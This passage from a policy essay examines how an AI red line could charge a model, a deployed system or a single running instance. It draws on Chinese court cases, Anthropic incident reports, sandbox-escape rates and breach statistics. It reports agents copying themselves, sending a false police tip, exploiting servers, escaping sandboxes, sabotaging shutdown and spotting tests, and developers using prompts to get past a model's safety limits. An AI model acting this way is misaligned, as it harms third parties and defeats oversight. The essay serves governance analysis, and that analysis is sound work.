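The most serious difference is in the tests. START I largely prohibited the two countries from encrypting the data their missiles sent back during test flights, so each could follow the other's tests. But AI developers test models on their own computers, and outsiders usually learn only what the developers choose to share. Vance could also assume that nobody would rely on a missile ability they had never tested. But a developer can sell an AI model that has acquired an ability the developer never intended or looked for.

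If one bad result counted against a whole model family, a developer would have a reason not to run the test. A treaty with such a rule would therefore have to require tests before release, preferably by someone other than the developer. It could treat an untested model as being as capable as comparable models, much as START I attributed warheads to a new missile based on how much it could lift.

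## Charging the deployed system

The United States defended its Mk-41 launchers in Romania by pointing out that the complete installation lacked the equipment to fire a Tomahawk. An accuser can similarly charge a deployed AI system as a whole, including its scaffold, filters and settings as well as its weights. A system can run commands and send files to other computers, which gives the accuser an act to charge. The accuser also doesn't have to work out how much of the behaviour came from the weights rather than the components around them, since the system includes both.

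The accuser has to say where the model stops and the rest of the system starts, because a rule may cover only one of them and they may belong to different companies.

### Where the model ends

Official definitions are little help in distinguishing a model from a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term but only 43 of an AI model, counting some twice. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as part of a system. The academic search covered only work in English, so other legal traditions may distinguish the two differently.

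Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions shaped American standards and the EU's AI Act. The OECD began with a scheme from a textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who later helped to write the World Economic Forum's red lines. It then changed what "model" meant twice:

- In 2019, a model was a representation of the outside world, such as a self-driving car's picture of how traffic moves. A separate "operational logic" turned what the car sensed into what it did.
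- In 2022, the OECD merged the two to simplify the scheme. Its text still described a representation, but its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been.
- In 2024, it called the model a core component that makes inferences. In the same document it also used the word for a representation, for any function from inputs to outputs, and for the policy that picks an agent's actions.

By 2024, "model" could therefore mean one part of a system or nearly everything that happens between its input and its output. The OECD said it had deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. The EU nevertheless built on these definitions in a law that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

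Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition for today's neural networks. A model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture is the exact set of calculations that uses those parameters. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. A part belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

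| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model) | Arguable | No | No |
| Retrieval database (documents the system searches for text to add to a prompt) | Yes, if built into the product | No | No |
| Filter made of written rules | Yes | No | No |
| Filter that is itself a trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
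| Fine-tuning adapter (a small file of extra weights attached to a base model) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained filters are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues say in one place that a trained filter may be part of the model and in another that filters belong to the rest of the system. Their rule that trained parts form one model when they produce a single result together and can't do so separately could settle the matter. An adapter meets this test because it does nothing without its base model. A classifier can judge text by itself, so it is better described as a second model inside the same system. On that reading, Anthropic's improved classifier for Fable 5 changed the system but not the original model.

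The test also classifies some changes differently even though they may have the same effect. The travel company could make its agents more persistent by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which changes only the system, or by training an adapter, which changes the model. If a law puts heavier duties on whoever makes a model, the company has a reason to prefer changing the prompt. Changing the prompt isn't necessarily safer, since a single line of instructions greatly increased scheming in the *SchemeArena* experiments.

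Under this definition, a model by itself never acts on the outside world, so a ban on acts such as self-copying should apply to systems.

Companies use "model" and "system" more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes the product's safety filters. Sun and colleagues recommend that each provider record in advance what it counts as its model. Such a record would help an investigator, but a red line should still define the boundary between model and system, because a company could otherwise draw it wherever its duties were lightest.

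Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. The travel company's agent reached the outside server through a file-transfer tool. If another firm supplied that tool, the answer could determine whether that firm provided part of the offending system or only something the system used.

### Whether safety depends on context

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which argues that, in all but a few cases, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

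They make the same point about weapons. A would-be bioterrorist mostly needs to ask ordinary questions about biology, so a model that never helped one would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and website blocklists for phishing.

The argument applies even to self-replication, which looks like a property of the model. Engineers routinely copy weights between servers, and the command for an approved backup can be identical to the command for an escape. The travel agent's copy was a violation because nobody had authorised it. Unlike a phisher, who can hide the harmful page from the model, the travel company can write its permissions into the system's settings and have the software check them before running a command. That is a good reason to apply a rule on unauthorised copying to the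 system.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse, and they think it is weaker for accidents, bias and attacks that slip hidden instructions into a model's input. Even within misuse they accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally gave intimate images made without the subject's consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented.

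Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepting many of their points but not the general rule. O'Keefe thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) connects the disagreement to two traditions. Safety engineers have long assessed a product in its context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will encounter. People who work on the most advanced AI usually study dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

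Some abilities would also be dangerous in most contexts. A model that could guide a beginner through every step of making a pathogen would be a threat almost anywhere that strangers could use it. A secure laboratory might use it safely, but once the weights are public, nobody can confine them there. If one in 100,000 people who download the model would use it to attack others, a million downloads would put it in the hands of about ten such people, even though nearly every copy would be harmless.

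How much this matters depends on what models can do, and the essay's judgements about that are from early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor judged the added risk from open models that find software vulnerabilities to be low. By June 2026, the US government was restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers demonstrated that ability in Fable 5. The argument about context still holds for phishing, where the output looks innocent, but it is much less persuasive for an ability that few users need and that could do enormous damage.

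### AlienChat

Chinese courts have already had to decide whether to blame a model or the product around it. AlienChat was a companion app in which users chatted with AI characters. Its developers connected the app to a foreign language model rather than training their own. They released the app in June 2023, and police arrested two of them in April 2024 after users complained about sexual content.

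In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to write sexual text came with the model and that their app merely gave users access to it.

The court found that the developers had written and revised system prompts to get past the model's moral limits, which let the model keep producing obscene text. They had also promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and a reward scheme for authors, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). About 24,000 of the app's 116,000 registered users had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan.

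Examiners read 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one chat classed as obscene. This is strong evidence that explicit chat was routine among paying users, but the sample excludes the larger number of users who never paid.

The defendants were right that a prompt can't make a model write text it is unable to write. But the prompts may also have been necessary, as the new scaffold was in the travel company example. Running the same model with neutral prompts on similar conversations would have tested the defence. If the share of obscene replies had stayed at 29%, the developers' prompts would have looked much less important.

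The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first appeal hearing in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology, as The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reported. On 3 December, the court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. Press reports of the ruling did not include the court's reasoning.

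Police and prosecutors had already disagreed about which of the two offences fitted, according to the Beijing News reporter Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Police detained one of the defendants for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating it, but eventually charged only dissemination. A production charge treats the developers as the makers of the chats, whereas a charge of dissemination alone implies that someone or something else made them, most obviously the model. The choice of offence did not affect the sentences, but it could matter a great deal under a red line that forbids only one of the two.

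In a second Chinese case, the court explained more clearly why the developers were responsible. Six people in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, bypassed a model's safety limits and sold a service that generated obscene text and images. Their customers generated more than 370,000 still images. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantial control over the output, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

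Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that a generative model usually comes with safety filters and is not itself a criminal tool. On this view, the defendants had turned a general tool into a criminal one. In the two cases, attempts to shift the blame to the model's maker and to the users failed. But both sets of defendants had worked to obtain the forbidden output, whereas the travel company never wanted its agent to copy itself. Evidence that the company designed the system would therefore not show the same intent.

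### Clearview and ChatGPT in Italy

A regulator can restrict one component of a system and leave the others alone. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from public websites and turned each into a string of numbers that a search engine could compare. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion images. Clearview argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the data.

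Clearview's 2022 settlement of a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union followed much the same division. According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview could no longer give most private organisations in the United States access to the database, and for five years it could not give access to anyone in Illinois. It could still sell the algorithm without the database, and it admitted no liability. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to storing the numbers, and Clearview had to stop operating there. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, not to a disagreement about what a model is.

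Restricting one component of a system works best when that component is hard to replace. Restricting the database made sense because the algorithm can't identify a stranger without pictures to search, and few customers could collect 50 billion of their own. Restricting a component would do less to stop a self-copying agent. The travel company could remove the agent's file-transfer tool, but anyone else with the weights could attach another in minutes.

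In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted the ChatGPT service, partly because OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service the following month after giving users more information and control over their data. The authority later fined the company €15 million.

The order stopped ChatGPT from operating in Italy, but it could not remove anything the model had already learned in training. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service. But an Italian company running the service on rented weights could have switched off the service without being able to answer the complaint about training.

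### Evidence of what was running

To charge a system, an accuser has to show which system it was. For the travel company, the record would need to cover the night of the outage and include:

- the version of the weights, along with settings such as the temperature
- the system prompt and anything the agent retrieved from a database or from its own memory
- the tools the agent could use and the permissions it had
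- the filters in force
- a log of the inputs, the model's outputs and the commands that the software ran

One way to preserve the first four is to hash each file, list the hashes and then hash the list. The final hash identifies the whole configuration. If the software logs it with every command, an investigator can later match the copying to the exact setup that produced it. The company would also have to keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash.

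The log must include inputs as well as commands. Otherwise, the company could easily defend itself by saying that a hacker had planted an instruction in a web page, or that an employee had changed the prompt for an hour. The drawback is that full inputs may contain customers' private messages. In the AlienChat case, examiners had to read thousands of intimate conversations.

If the company rents its model, an investigator may also need the provider's records, which could include filters or instructions that the customer never sees. The company's and provider's logs would need synchronized clocks. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They think misuse is easier to spot afterwards than to prevent inside the model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account together.

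### When a small change makes a new system

Defining a system by its exact configuration lets a company avoid a finding by making a small change. If the travel company changes one sentence of the prompt, a finding about the earlier system no longer strictly applies. With two versions of the weights, five prompts, four sets of tools and three filters, the company can assemble 120 different systems without writing anything new. At 10,000 test runs each, an inspector would need 1.2 million runs to test them all, and the company could add more prompts during the testing.

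The AlienChat court did not have this problem because it was judging people for what they had done over many months. It could treat their changes to the prompts as further evidence against them. An order that withdraws one configuration from the market does not carry over in this way when the configuration changes.

A regulator could instead define the system as the continuously operated product, whatever its current version, and presume that a finding still applies after each update. This would extend the type rule to successive versions of one product. As with variants of a model, the company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had made a change that prevents the behaviour, such as blocking the travel agents' connections to outside servers.

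The presumption should also work in the other direction. A system that passed its tests with a filter in place should lose its clearance when the company removes the filter, even if the weights and the product's name stay the same. When a change is hard to classify, the regulator could repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect. A new colour scheme would need no retesting, but adding a tool that can open network connections would need the full test for self-copying.

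Some systems also change without anyone updating them. An agent with a memory writes notes during one task and reads them during the next. Sun and colleagues count this memory store as part of the agent's system. Even if the travel company started 200 agents from the same files on the same morning, each would have had different notes by the night of the outage, so the company could have been running 200 slightly different systems.

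## Charging a single running instance

In the travel company example, only one of the 200 agents copied itself to an outside server, and its log contains the commands. An accuser who charges that agent alone doesn't have to argue about what the other 199 would have done. But the accuser does have to explain why it is a separate defendant, since all 200 run the same weights in the same scaffold.

### What separates instances with the same weights

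An instance can be recognised by its context, which is all the text it has received and produced so far. It may also have its own saved memory and permissions. It works for a particular principal, meaning the person or organisation whose task it is carrying out, and runs for a particular period. Hardware does not identify an instance, because a single conversation can move between chips in several data centres, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

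Any of these can determine whether a breach happens. If two of the travel company's agents were alike except that one had read a file containing the old password, only that agent could have logged in to the outside server.

Instances that run the same weights and start out identical can also differ in whether they cross a red line, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

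### Where an instance begins and ends

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group had used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the name that one of the others left in the records. Depending on how one counts, the story involves a single AI actor or dozens.

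Sub-agents are a problem because they can separate an act from the reason for it. Suppose the travel company's agent had started a sub-agent just to transfer some files. The main agent would never have run the copy command, and the sub-agent would have had no information that the destination was forbidden. A useful record would list the sub-agent as a new instance and include which agent started it and with what instructions, so that an accuser could charge both agents together.

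Saved memory makes it hard to say when an instance ends. If the company stops an agent and restarts it with the same notes and task, treating the second run as a new instance would let the company erase the agent's history. But the company could also restart five agents from those notes, and none of the five would have a better claim to be the original. All five could inherit the history, while anything one did after the split would count only against that one.

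The company may also move an agent to a newer model halfway through a task. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced over time until none of the originals is left. Someone investigating a single act can avoid this puzzle if the log records which weights produced the command.

How much these boundaries matter depends on the purpose of the charge. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies an agent with stable goals that the law could try to deter. For thin identity, it hardly matters whether the travel company was running one agent or six, as long as every record can be traced to the company.

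Thick identity is harder to establish because, to deter, a penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, courts have to punish both.

### Proposals to make instances traceable

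The owner of the outside server sees only a strange file and has to trace it to an agent, then to a person. The most direct way to do this would be to attach an identifier to the agent's acts. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through "algorithmic corporations", legal entities run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. Every official act, such as making a contract, would carry a digital certificate unique to the corporation, and the corporation's owners would have to disclose their identities.

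The certificate would show which corporation acted, though not necessarily which of its AIs. A more serious gap is that an act without a certificate would not legally count as the corporation's. People doing business with the corporation can insist on seeing the certificate, but an agent that copies itself to a stranger's server needs only a password, so the acts a red line forbids are the least likely to carry an identifier.

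*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register of agents, modelled on company registration. If the law held users or developers liable for their agents, the register would have to link each agent to an accountable person or business and show where to serve legal papers. Anyone transacting with an agent could be required to check its registration. A government could then shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration.

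A bank or a supplier has good reason to make that check, but the owner of a hacked server never gets the chance. The register would also need a rule on what counts as one agent. If the travel company registers all 200 of its maintenance agents under one entry, revoking that entry stops them all but doesn't help identify the one that did the copying. If each agent has its own entry, revoking one stops only that agent, and the company can register a replacement the same morning.

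Unlike a certificate or a register, logs record what an instance did step by step. But the company running the agent normally keeps them, and it may delete them or fail to search them properly. Searching them can be hard. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

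That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of sub-agents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had found no other incident as severe as those four.

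### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Nineteen days later, Anthropic found a less severe case in its test logs. On the night of 18 July, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 had been making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. One page, on the Philadelphia police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described a real unsolved killing and had a form for tips, which the agent filled in and sent.

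The agent claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

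The site recorded the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

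Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes several other things Claude did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

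Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of this conduct as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because no instruction prohibited using forms. The agent had invented a task that nobody should have carried out on a live police site.

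Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company has built that can block an agent's action, end the task and alert a human. The classifier looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It might not have stopped the false tip, since that agent was supposed to be on the web and was only filling in a form.

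### What charging the instance can achieve

None of Anthropic's changes targeted the agent that sent the tip. Its run had almost certainly ended weeks before anyone learned what it had done, so there was nothing left to shut down.

Shutting down a single agent achieves little, even if it is still running. If the travel company replaces the agent that copied itself with another started from the same files, the expected number of future breaches stays the same. If the company doesn't replace it, and all 200 agents were equally likely to copy themselves, the number falls by half a percent. Shutting down an agent does more good when the breach is still under way, or when the cause is something the other agents lack, such as a password in its saved notes, though the copy on the outside server may have the same notes.

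The better reason to charge an instance is that its records show what happened and who was in control. If a customer had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to send the police a false tip, the weights, the form and the wording could have been identical, but the customer would have been to blame. Only the records of the actual run show that Anthropic set the task and wrote the instructions that left forms out.

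It is much less clear that anyone could punish an instance. It owns nothing, so it can't pay a fine, and a new instance started from the same weights has no record of what happened to the last one. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that AI agents are conscious, but they think the law could still deter them, because agents pursue goals and adapt when the consequences of an action change. For that to work, an agent would have to learn of the penalty while it was running, and the penalty would have to interfere with its goals.

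Shutting down one copy may not do that. In experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues, who cite the experiments, think this suggests that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. Such a model would lose little if one copy were shut down.

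The algorithmic corporation is meant to solve this by giving AIs shared assets that a court could seize. It might work, but the defendant would then be a corporation with owners and property rather than a single instance.

Charging one instance at a time also makes every event look isolated. Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents in the four cybersecurity incidents. Yet in one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Charging each instance would produce four cases against defendants that no longer existed, and none of the cases would address what the instances had in common.

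Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic replicated the scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82%, falling to roughly 31–33% with the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Conduct that recurs that often is not peculiar to one instance, though how many events establish a pattern is a separate question.

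### A flaw in one item or a flaw in the design

Product liability law has long distinguished a defect in a single item from a defect in the product's design. In the United States, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is generally liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect, such as bottle glass that is specified too thin, affects every item made to the same plan. The injured person then often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

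Someone harmed by an AI agent might prefer to allege a manufacturing defect, because the company couldn't defend itself by proving that it had been careful. In the Philadelphia case, the argument would be that Anthropic intended to make an honest agent and that this one turned out dishonest. (Nobody sold the police anything, so the case is useful here only as an illustration.)

The trouble with that argument is that the agent, unlike a cracked bottle, had no flaw that the other copies lacked. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000 because of the random choice of words, every copy carries the same risk, so the flaw is in the design. A safer alternative was also easy to find in Philadelphia, since Anthropic could have told the agent not to submit forms.

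Some faults belong to particular instances. A file may become corrupted, or an employee may give one agent permissions meant for another. In the four cybersecurity incidents, a misconfiguration gave internet access to tests that Anthropic's partner had built to run without it. That resembles a manufacturing defect, because those runs departed from the intended set-up, but it explains only how the models could reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and correcting the connection would not change that.

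## One occurrence or a measured rate

The log of the travel company's agent proves that the agent copied itself once, but it doesn't show whether it would do so once in ten runs or once in ten million. A red line could treat the single event as a violation or require proof of how often the behaviour occurs (the breach rate). The choice determines how much testing is needed to support a charge and which companies are most likely to be in violation.

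### Why the same prompt can lead to different conduct

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. An agent's early choices then affect what happens later, such as whether it finds the old password.

A single run can therefore mislead in either direction. In one of the four cybersecurity incidents from the previous section, an internal Anthropic research model realised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it backed off in only about 5.5% of attempts. The original run alone would have made the model look far more cautious than it was.

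Small changes in the conditions can also change the rate substantially. Anthropic reran the moment when Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company's website during an exercise, and the model took some action against the site in 69% of reruns. When the site had a banner refusing access, that fell to 23%, and in most of those the model only read from the site. A forceful prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's breach rate therefore has to be stated for a particular set of conditions.

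The choice of denominator matters just as much. The four incidents comprised seven runs out of about 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search, or one in 69 million. The first scan found six of those runs among about 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access, or one in 23,500. The wider search included many tests with no hacking in them, so its rate is much less informative about hacking exercises. A company could also count an agent's actions instead of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, so the rate per action would look far lower.

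A rule that sets a maximum rate has to specify the system, its tools and settings, the population of prompts, and what counts as one run.

### From a rate to a number of breaches

If each use has the same independent chance p of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in N uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system breaches a red line once per million uses on average, the probability of at least one breach in ten million independent uses is 99.995%. The expected number of breaches is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, or ten.

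Testers face the reverse problem of working out what a clean record proves. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean trials, a developer can therefore say only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If each trial takes an hour, that is 342 years of running time, or twelve and a half days with 10,000 agents running at once. A leading laboratory could run that many agents, but the travel company probably couldn't.

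A developer that sees no breaches in 3,000 trials can't rule out 10,000 breaches across ten million expected uses. The same caution applies to any test that finds nothing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four models. That is reassuring, but how low a sabotage rate it can establish depends on the number of independent trials.

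### When trials are not independent

Running one scenario 100 times is much less informative than running 100 scenarios once. Anthropic made this point about its own reruns, noting that more samples from the same actions would barely improve precision because the results were so highly correlated. Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

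Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and r is 0.5. Its 3,000 clean trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

Correlation also changes what to expect after release. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes agents copy themselves once in 10,000 uses, and that they otherwise never do. The average rate is still one in a million. But the chance of any breach in ten million uses is now about 1%, whereas it would be 99.995% if breaches were independent. If the flaw is there, the company should expect about 1,000 breaches. A company that knows only the average rate therefore can't tell whether it faces occasional breaches or a small chance of a large number of them.

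### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid running millions of trials. A prompt that produces no breach when tested once may still have a small chance of producing one, which Jones, Tong and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). One can estimate it by running the prompt many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

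Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few worst prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that their elicitation probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. If one takes the negative natural logarithm of the worst prompt's probability, the result shrinks by roughly the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. In this invented example, it halves each time:

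| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt causes a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

In practice, the researchers fitted a line through the ten worst prompts in the test set and extended it.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared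 with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe system.

Jones and colleagues also tested a behaviour close to the travel company's problem. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as moving its own weights to an outside server, and varied the system prompt. From test samples in which no system prompt led the model to choose the misaligned answer, they forecast how often one would in a larger set. These forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler model. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with real tools.

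The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same population as the test prompts, an assumption that is false if attackers adapt or customers find new uses. The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas ten million uses is more than 3,000 times larger than a test of 3,000 trials. A forecast is therefore a good reason to test further or delay a release, but weak evidence that a company has exceeded a legal limit.

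A related approach is to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour without waiting for them to occur. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this and finds that no earlier training method beats the simple baseline of running the model until it produces some examples, then fine-tuning it on them. Collecting those first examples is hardest when the behaviour is very rare.

### What the Mythos 5.2 figures support

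Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The percentages set only a minimum for the number of scenarios. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each ran the same scenarios once, there were at least 359, because no smaller number produces both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With exactly 359, Mythos 5.2 would have broken out in 11 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 12. The 95% range for Mythos 5.2 would be about 1.7% to 5.4%, which easily includes Opus 5.5's 3.3%.

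A standard formula gives the number of independent scenarios per model at which a difference between two observed rates, p₁ and p₂, becomes statistically significant:

n ≈ 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes about 60,000 scenarios per model. Telling Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5 takes far fewer, because even 40 scenarios each would give counts of about 1 and 16, a difference that chance would almost never produce. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape sandboxes, and this is convincing when the comparison is with Mythos 5. Without a very large test, a regulator should treat Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as tied.

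Small samples can show that a problem is serious. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. That is too wide to tell whether Mythos 5 does this more or less often than a model with a rate of 15%, but it rules out a rate of one in a thousand under those conditions.

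None of these figures measures how often breaches occur in ordinary use, because the testers created conditions in which a breach was possible or tempting. The figures also may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model with stronger safeguards.

### Models that suspect a test

A bigger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in UK AI Security Institute tests.

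Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never copies itself when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 80% of 3,000 clean trials, only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its rate of copying in that situation is then 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, five times the 0.1% the developer would have calculated from all 3,000. Even those 600 trials may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from recognising the test.

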